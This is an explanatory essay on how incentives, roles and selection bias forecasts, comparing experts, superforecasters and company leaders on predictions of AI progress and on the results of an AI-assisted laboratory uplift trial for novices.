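Weather forecasters have a motive to exaggerate the chance of rain, since people who get soaked complain more than people who carried an umbrella for nothing. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places by The Weather Channel, a private US company. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. From April to September, the gap was 8.6 points.

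Fear of complaints may not be the explanation, however. The company's meteorologists edited a description such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probabilities to match. The software seemed to treat all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent, which could explain why the low forecasts were so inaccurate. Fear of complaints also doesn't easily explain why the company's forecasts for eight days ahead, which meteorologists rarely edited, were 5.2 points too high on average.

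The US National Weather Service, a public agency, erred in the other direction. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) analyzed almost 13 million forecasts from the agency and two companies. In the warm half of the year, the agency's forecasts for three days ahead gave an average 15.8% chance of rain, but it rained 21.9% of the time. The gap may be partly an artifact, because the agency usually left the smallest chances blank and Bickel and colleagues counted the blanks as zero. Still, these results don't support the idea that the agency exaggerated rain, and they are hard to explain as an effect of knowing meteorology.

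### Jobs that push forecasts up or down

The clearest evidence that a job can bias a forecast comes from an experiment that assigned jobs at random. Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2011), in *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy*, had 72 business students draw envelopes to decide who would play a company's marketing director, production director or forecasting executive. Each student received sales charts for 20 products and a forecast for each, then made a forecast of their own. A third of the students received an unaltered statistical forecast, with these results:

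| Source of forecast | Average error (positive means too high) |
|---|---|
| Marketing director | +8.93% |
| Production director | −9.43% |
| Forecasting executive | +0.49% |
| Statistical model | −0.64% |

The students had taken the same course and been assigned their roles at random, so differences in expertise can't explain the gap of 18 percentage points between marketing and production. But the instructions made it fairly obvious which way each group should forecast. The marketing directors read that high forecasts motivate sales staff and that the cost of extra stock was not their problem, while the production directors read that optimistic forecasts had wasted money on inventory. The experiment shows that people will adjust a forecast to suit a role, but real managers may do so less.

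The three roles' biases add up to almost zero, so a committee with one of each would be unbiased on average. A committee with two marketing directors and one production director would forecast about 2.8% too high. The average of the balanced committees' individual forecasts missed actual sales by 13.8%, compared with 12.5% for the statistical model, because the members' adjustments added errors of their own. When the groups discussed a second set of products and agreed on a forecast, they did about as well as the model.

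In companies, the direction of the bias can depend on how the forecast is used. According to Jain, who writes for demand planners, salespeople tend to forecast low when the forecast determines their sales quota. Otherwise, with the same knowledge of customers, they prefer to forecast high so that there is enough stock to fill orders. Strategic Finance's *Demand Forecasts in Organizational Planning* describes an agricultural chemical maker whose sales managers had a reason to exaggerate demand, because planners had to divide scarce ingredients among several products.

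Start-ups seeking investors overstate their future profits by more the further ahead they forecast. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias* summarizes a study of private US companies in which profit forecasts were too high by an average of 35% at one year, 67% at three years and 122% at five. But the companies' one-year revenue forecasts were too low, by 41% among retailers. The researchers suggest that forecasting low revenue in the first year emphasizes the need for new money, while forecasting high profits later makes the company attractive to investors. They inferred these motives from the pattern of errors, and founders may sincerely believe their five-year plans.

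A company can limit such biases by making departments defend their numbers to one another. *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2006) describes how one company, Leitax, did this successfully by having its departments agree on a single forecast. This works best when the departments have opposing interests. If everyone in a group would be blamed for missing a danger, nobody has a reason to argue for a lower number.

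### Who chooses to study a danger

A group of specialists can also have a high average estimate because people who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of working on it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 biology graduates with identical training, 80 put the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next 50 years at 5% and the other 20 put it at 20%, so the average is 8%. Four of the first group and ten of the second take jobs in pandemic prevention. The average among these 14 new specialists is 15.7%, more than twice the 6.7% average among the 86 who chose other careers. Nobody has changed their mind or learned anything on the job. The gap will widen if specialists who come to think the danger is small leave for other work.

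The specialists may still be right. If the real chance is 20%, their average is much closer to the truth than the other graduates'. The ten worried graduates may have read the evidence more carefully, and what they learned may be why they gave a high estimate and chose the career. But selection makes agreement among specialists weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed were less likely to join. Selection could also be one reason domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters did.

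In some fields, poor forecasters also tend to drop out. Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon (2020), in *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?*, followed economists who predicted monthly US inflation. Those whose forecasts had been inaccurate over the previous five months were more likely to stop submitting them, although the data don't show whether they lost their jobs, retired or were promoted. Economists can check their forecasts against new inflation figures every month, but specialists in rare disasters seldom get such feedback, so their field has no comparable way of losing its worst forecasters.

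### Experts who were less pessimistic

Expertise itself doesn't seem to make people pessimistic. Benchimol and colleagues studied two periods when economists disagreed about whether prices would fall, one around the 2008 financial crisis and the other in 2015. They treated predicting deflation, a general fall in prices, as a sign of pessimism because economists consider deflation very harmful. Forecasters with more experience were less likely to predict it, and so were those who had worked at a central bank.

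The months when deflation did occur help show whether this was good judgment or complacency. In those months, the link with central bank experience was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Benchimol and colleagues interpret this as a sign that former central bankers were less optimistic when pessimism was justified. But only 212 of the 336 forecasts were for those months, so the effect may have been too small to detect. The more experienced forecasters were still less likely to predict deflation when it was happening, so their optimism in those months was a mistake.

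Benchimol and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Veress and Kaiser, who found that economists in public service tend to be pessimistic about the stock market while bankers are too optimistic. Both groups know economics, so their training is unlikely to explain the difference. They may have different incentives, or cautious people may prefer public service.

Other experts err toward optimism too. Planners in the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied raised sales forecasts too often, and Önkal and colleagues describe optimism as pervasive in marketing forecasts. Tetlock's nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than people outside the field. These results suggest that the direction of experts' bias depends on their jobs, incentives and selection, and that expertise does not generally make people pessimistic.

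### How to tell bias from knowledge

A specialist's high estimate of a danger could reflect bias, better information or both. When outcomes are frequent enough, an organization can check whether the specialist's errors mostly go in one direction. If the forecasts are honest medians, about half the outcomes should be above them and half below. With ten unrelated outcomes, at least nine would fall on the same side by chance only about 2% of the time. The outcomes must come from varied conditions, though, because ten tax forecasts made during a single boom could all be too low for the same reason.

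Biased forecasts can still be useful. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts exaggerated the chance of rain, but their average squared error was 36% lower than if the company had forecast the average chance every day. Users with the records could correct the bias and keep that advantage.

Asking a specialist for both a median and a cautious figure lets an organization check the caution separately from the forecast. The emergency physician could report a median of 10 beds and a cautious figure of 16.4. Over many heat waves, demand should exceed the median about half the time and the cautious figure about one time in ten. If it almost never exceeds the cautious figure, the safety margin is too large. Other people can also set their own margins from the median. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes a 1993 warning that leaving out uncertainty generally does the greatest possible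 damage to a forecast's quality and value.

When the danger is too rare to produce a useful record, the organization can compare the specialists with people who have similar training but a different job and no stake in the answer. Both groups should first estimate the risk privately. Suppose the specialists say 30% and the outsiders say 10%. The specialists then explain their evidence, and everyone privately estimates again. If the outsiders move to 25%, most of the gap probably came from information they had lacked, although some of them may just be deferring. If they stay near 10%, the specialists' estimate probably depends more on their incentives or on what they believed before they entered the field. The outsiders could also be underrating good evidence, so the comparison can't prove who is right.

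Changing the job gives a cleaner test, because the person and their knowledge stay the same. If a company stops using sales forecasts to set quotas and its salespeople immediately raise their forecasts, the old numbers were probably low because of the quotas. A safety department could similarly tell its reviewers that nobody will blame them for a best estimate that turns out too low, then see whether their estimates fall.

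## How well experts have predicted AI progress

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters, the generalists with the best past records, underestimated it by more than domain experts did.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict how AI systems would score on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50%. Most of these forecasters were generalists, so their error doesn't show whether AI specialists would have done better.

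### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to both groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even so, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion barely moved either group toward the other.

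By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four questions about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute lists the probability that each group had given to the results AI systems achieved:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
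| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were unrelated, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so anyone who failed to foresee that improvement was likely to give all four results too low a probability. If we count them as a single surprise, they favor the experts by only about 3 to 1.

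In climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. The AI experts may have understood their technology better than the superforecasters did, or they may just have been enthusiastic about it, as specialists in other technologies are about theirs.

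Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. An organization that wanted forecasts on all these subjects in 2022 would therefore have gained much more from combining people's answers than from choosing the right kind of person. Individual forecasters were less accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, and even the median didn't clearly beat that rule.

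### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the institute has also run a regular survey on AI, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, many of them about the next year or two, so that researchers can soon start checking the predictions.

The panel defines "expert" broadly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the second survey, counts 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks. An economist on the panel may know a lot about how companies adopt software but little about how engineers train AI models. In the first three surveys, though, these groups made similar forecasts on average, so a narrower definition would probably not have changed the results much.

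The experts' first short-range forecasts were too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. Progress was therefore less sudden than the scores suggest, but the experts had still expected reaching 33% to take five more years.

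By spring 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts. In a survey from April 20 to May 11, the institute asked about time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation organization METR. The version in the survey was the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes successfully 80% of the time. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median forecasts:

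| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast for the end of the year had already come true, and the other two nearly had.

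The superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the experts. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, experts who took part in both the summer 2025 and spring 2026 surveys raised their average forecast by 0.20 points, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. That left the superforecasters slightly lower, at 7.89 against 8.06. They now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2047, slightly sooner than the experts, who expected it in 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost, and both dates are conditional on it arriving before 2100. The experts' advantage in 2022 may therefore have come partly from paying attention to AI earlier than everyone else, and it shrank once AI was in the news every day.

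Most forecasts in the later surveys can't be scored yet. The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was mainly about risks, and the tenth, covered in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the ninth survey gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. That would have counted as a restriction on release if Anthropic had not already released the models.

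### People who follow AI closely

People who spent much of their time thinking about AI did better at short range. In a survey for 2025 by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted AI benchmark scores and other measures for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

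| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

They were also nearly right about a fifth benchmark, on machine-learning research. About three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, so most were not senior specialists. They had an easier task than the tournament's participants because they were forecasting only one year ahead. Soon after the survey opened, the organizers also updated its reference figures to include OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%.

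Revenue surprised them more. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the result was $30.4 billion. Many seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That half forecast no more accurately than the rest, which suggests that expecting fast progress is not enough to predict it well.

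The writer Benjamin Todd compared a wider range of forecasters over a longer period, 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

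Todd forecast faster progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, and AI systems reached 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's time horizons, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. If he is right, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was far too low, and their date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks also looks too late.

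Some cautious forecasts were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026. Todd's ranking also depends on a few related questions from one period of unusually fast progress, and people who expected everything to progress fast would do well on nearly all of them.

### Milestones that came years early

The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. One milestone was AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, the researchers' median estimate for this milestone was about 2054.

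AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years ahead of that estimate. The problem, Navier–Stokes, is about the equations of fluid flow. Formally validating the solution could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The researchers, whose median was 2054, could sensibly have given success by 2026 a 5% chance, and things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off". One such miss would prove little, but these forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue.

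The expert panel came closer. Murphy and colleagues found that in late summer 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. This was an easier target than the one in the researchers' survey, because AI only had to help. The panel had also seen AI reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July.

Surveys of AI researchers may be especially unreliable because the answers depend so heavily on how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Companies need time to adopt new machines, but 69 years is a very long delay. Many respondents had probably never worked out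 a forecast before someone asked them for one, and expertise in training models doesn't include practice at forecasting.

Professional forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would be able to do their own work. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described a disagreement between Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and Cowen thought it would need one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's test. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters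 made in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the question, but its objection is reasonable. Even if AI systems need another year or two to win a live contest, Cowen's estimate will have been much closer than Silver's.

### Why forecasts were too slow

Many forecasters saw that progress had accelerated but expected it to slow again. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty and would have worked well if progress had slowed, but it guaranteed forecasts that were too low if the faster trend continued or accelerated further.

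The panel's forecasts of time horizons imply that the experts expected a large slowdown. An increase from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, time horizons would reach eight hours in September 2027, after about one and a quarter more doublings. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies that each doubling would take roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies 10 to 20 months. This calculation is rough because the two medians may reflect different people's views, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the experts strongly expected the trend to fade.

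Participants in the 2022 tournament made a similar assumption about spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs with estimates from Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, spending would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the superforecasters' highest rate, 2.4 at the experts' highest rate, and 4 to 26 at Epoch's rates. Forecasters who expect so much less spending on training will also expect weaker models.

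Another error was to treat exponential growth as linear. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model answers 2% of questions correctly, and the odds of a correct answer double every four months. The score will be about 4% after four months, 14% after a year and 57% after two years. Someone who sees the first two-point rise and expects the same every four months will predict 8% after a year and 14% after two. That forecast is only six points too low after a year, which might look like bad luck, but 43 points too low after two.

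Superforecasters may have been especially prone to rely on how rarely things change, a habit that serves them well on most subjects. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends. Suppose there are 38 yes-or-no questions about whether something will change dramatically, and the answer is yes only for the four about AI. A forecaster who says 5% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.097, where lower is better. One who says 25% every time does much better on AI but scores worse overall, at 0.115. Someone who says 25% for AI and 5% for everything else would score 0.061, but would need to know beforehand that AI is different.

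Some people who expected high benchmark scores still doubted that these would lead to discoveries. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. A good argument for this was that a model can learn from many worked examples of standard methods but not from proofs that nobody has found. The gap turned out to be much smaller than he expected.

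These errors usually show up as repeated revisions in the same direction. The 2023 survey's median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved toward earlier dates. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. When the revisions keep going the same way, the forecaster is probably underreacting to each piece of news.

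Extending a trend works when it has been steady for years, and trends in AI capabilities have been much steadier than trends in politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed, including a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided by ideology. *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, has been roughly right about technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026.

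### Company leaders: knowledge or optimism?

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' predictions before believing them, even if they have been the most accurate forecasters. When a leader said that something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Experts did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known predictions. It had settled five by early September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, xAI's Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

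The two records measure different things. The website picks the most prominent predictions and checks whether they came true on time, so a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. Todd is more interested in how late they were. Suppose a leader says six months, a researcher says ten years, and the event happens after 15 months. The leader is marked wrong for missing the deadline by nine months. The researcher was off by almost nine years, but nobody notices because the predicted date is still far away. The leader's forecast was much more useful to an organization that needs to prepare.

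Leaders do know things that other people don't, such as how models perform months before release and how much computing power their companies have ordered. This knowledge should help most with forecasts up to about a year ahead, the range in which Todd's rule has worked. It should help much less with predicting how other companies will use the technology or what will happen to jobs.

But optimism could have produced much of the same record. Leaders have mostly erred by predicting events too early. They also have reasons to sound optimistic, since they need to attract investors and staff, and start-ups seeking money tend to exaggerate their future profits. The record is also affected by who became a leader. People who expected fast progress were more likely to start AI companies, and those companies became important because progress was fast. If AI had stalled in 2023, the skeptics would look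 right, and few people would now be asking for the founders' forecasts.

The comparison with climate technology supports the same conclusion, because experts there were just as hopeful and turned out to be wrong. The panel supports it too, because members who worked in industry didn't expect noticeably faster progress than economists did. If ordinary inside knowledge of the industry were enough to foresee rapid progress, they should have expected it to be faster. However, most of them didn't work at the leading AI companies, so they may not have had the information that matters.

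Knowledge probably explains some of the leaders' accuracy in predicting the next few months, while optimism seems to better explain the direction of their errors. Todd's correction is worth using for short-range claims about what AI will be able to do. But it comes from a single period of fast progress, so it could fail badly if progress slowed, and there is little basis for applying it to forecasts of five or ten years.

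To learn more, a company about to train a new model could ask its leaders to rank 20 benchmarks by how much the model will improve on each. Outside experts could privately do the same. Expecting everything to improve quickly doesn't help someone rank the benchmarks, so if the leaders' rankings were consistently more accurate, the reason would have to be something they knew.

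## How well experts have predicted the results of AI safety studies

Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but in two well-known experiments in 2025 they overestimated how much it would help people. The experiments tested whether AI could guide beginners through laboratory work and whether it made skilled programmers faster.

Researchers call this kind of experiment an uplift study. They give some people access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare the results. Governments and AI companies want to know, for example, whether a chatbot could help someone with no training make a biological weapon. The answer depends on what that person can do as well as on the information the chatbot can provide. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory experiment, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that careful uplift studies take months, but companies often have only days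 or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Anyone deciding whether to release a model may therefore have to rely on a forecast of what a study would find.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave everyone a four-hour course on using AI, then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models lacked their usual filters against dangerous questions.

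*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which participants had eight weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions, to attempt five laboratory tasks without a teacher or instructions. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed all three (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%).

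That difference could easily be due to chance, because there were so few successes. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

On less demanding measures, the AI group looked slightly better. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% in the easiest core task. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. AI probably helped beginners a little, but a very large effect is unlikely.

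### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 17 virologists and 30 biosecurity experts, who work on preventing dangerous outbreaks, to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks:

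| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Even the superforecasters expected too much from AI. If 16% of beginners with AI could complete the tasks, as they forecast, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in 280 trials. The virologists' forecast of 40% implied about 31 successes.

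The superforecasters were nearly right about people without AI but wrongly expected AI to double the completion rate. The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI. Their forecast for people without AI was already 23 points too high, which accounts for about two thirds of their 35-point error for people with AI. They expected AI to raise the rate by only a third, which is close to the increase Hong and colleagues estimated with their model for the core tasks.

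Adding the domain experts to the superforecasters made the combined forecast worse. For the group with AI, the superforecasters' median was 11 points too high, while the median of all 77 people was 22 points too high. The experts increased an error the superforecasters were already making, as the extra specialists did in the hospital example. On the AI benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' predictions were too low and the experts' were less so, so adding experts would probably have improved the forecast.

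The differences between the groups are uncertain, however. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. If virologists held the same views as the others, differences at least this large would still arise by chance about 6.5% and 18% of the time. The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the domain experts was weaker, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727. None of these results meets the usual 5% standard. But the tests compare means, so a few extreme forecasts can cause them to miss a real difference between medians.

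Parry and colleagues therefore also used a bootstrap, drawing many new samples at random from the people who had answered. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They call this ordering robust, although it may have failed in almost a quarter of the samples.

A ranking of individuals suggests that the virologists really were less accurate. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to background, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of the top 15 including no virologists. However, the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same trial. If a third of the beginners had succeeded, the same forecasts would have made the virologists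 look the most accurate. Parry and colleagues say that forecasting skill may matter more than domain expertise in predicting trials like this one, but that a single noisy result can't settle the question.

### Why specialists misjudge beginners

People who are good at a task are often poor at predicting how beginners will do. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Pamela Hinds (1999) asked people to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Experts predicted less accurately than people with intermediate experience because they underestimated the difficulty, and techniques meant to correct this bias barely improved their predictions. Virologists may similarly have stopped noticing the steps that beginners find hard. They may also have pictured their own students, who have a supervisor and a tested procedure, while the trial's participants had neither. Parry and colleagues didn't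 test these explanations.

Fear of misuse is a less likely explanation. The biosecurity experts' work could make them pessimistic about danger, but their forecasts were lower than the virologists'. Fear of AI also wouldn't explain why the virologists' forecasts for people without AI were so much higher than the superforecasters'.

Specialists overestimated beginners at some tasks but not all. Hong and colleagues had expected the first core task, cell culture, to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group succeeded. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected, with success rates of 18% and 12%. The virologists' median forecast that 30% would complete all three tasks implied that at least 30% would complete each one, which was far too high for the two hardest.

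The trial's designers also overestimated beginners, even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests. When they calculated how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A trial of about 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the completion rate they actually saw, the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

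In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined forecasts for 100 social science projects and found that people also overestimated effects there, on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the project's own field did not help, and more confident people were less accurate. The average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be larger. Part of the error in the AI forecasts may therefore have come from a general tendency to overestimate how well interventions work.

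### The virology test that AI had already matched

Forecasters in an earlier survey about AI and biology erred in the opposite direction. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would gain various abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. When the researchers had virologists take the test for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, could already match the top team.

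Most of the experts had a doctorate, and more than half reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Yet neither they nor the generalists, who were skilled forecasters, recognized how close AI was. The experts may have known what the questions required but not how quickly language models were improving.

The mistake also lowered their risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Someone who gives both numbers can't consistently put the chance of AI matching the team in time above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This limit is only rough for the group, since the two medians may reflect different experts' views. If the experts had known that AI could already match the team, they would have put the risk about five times as high, by their own estimates.

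They might not have accepted that conclusion. The survey about the Active Site trial took place after AI had matched the virologists, and its median forecaster still put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate slightly. Perhaps the later group thought the test mattered less than the earlier group had. People may also overreact to a hypothetical event when they concentrate on it for a survey, then react less when it happens.

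The laboratory results changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. People who had predicted the trial most accurately started with a lower median of 0.18%, but views varied so much within both groups that we can conclude little from the difference. A forecaster could be quite wrong about beginners in a laboratory and still have a reasonable estimate of the risk, because the risk also depends on skilled attackers, accidents and how often anyone tries.

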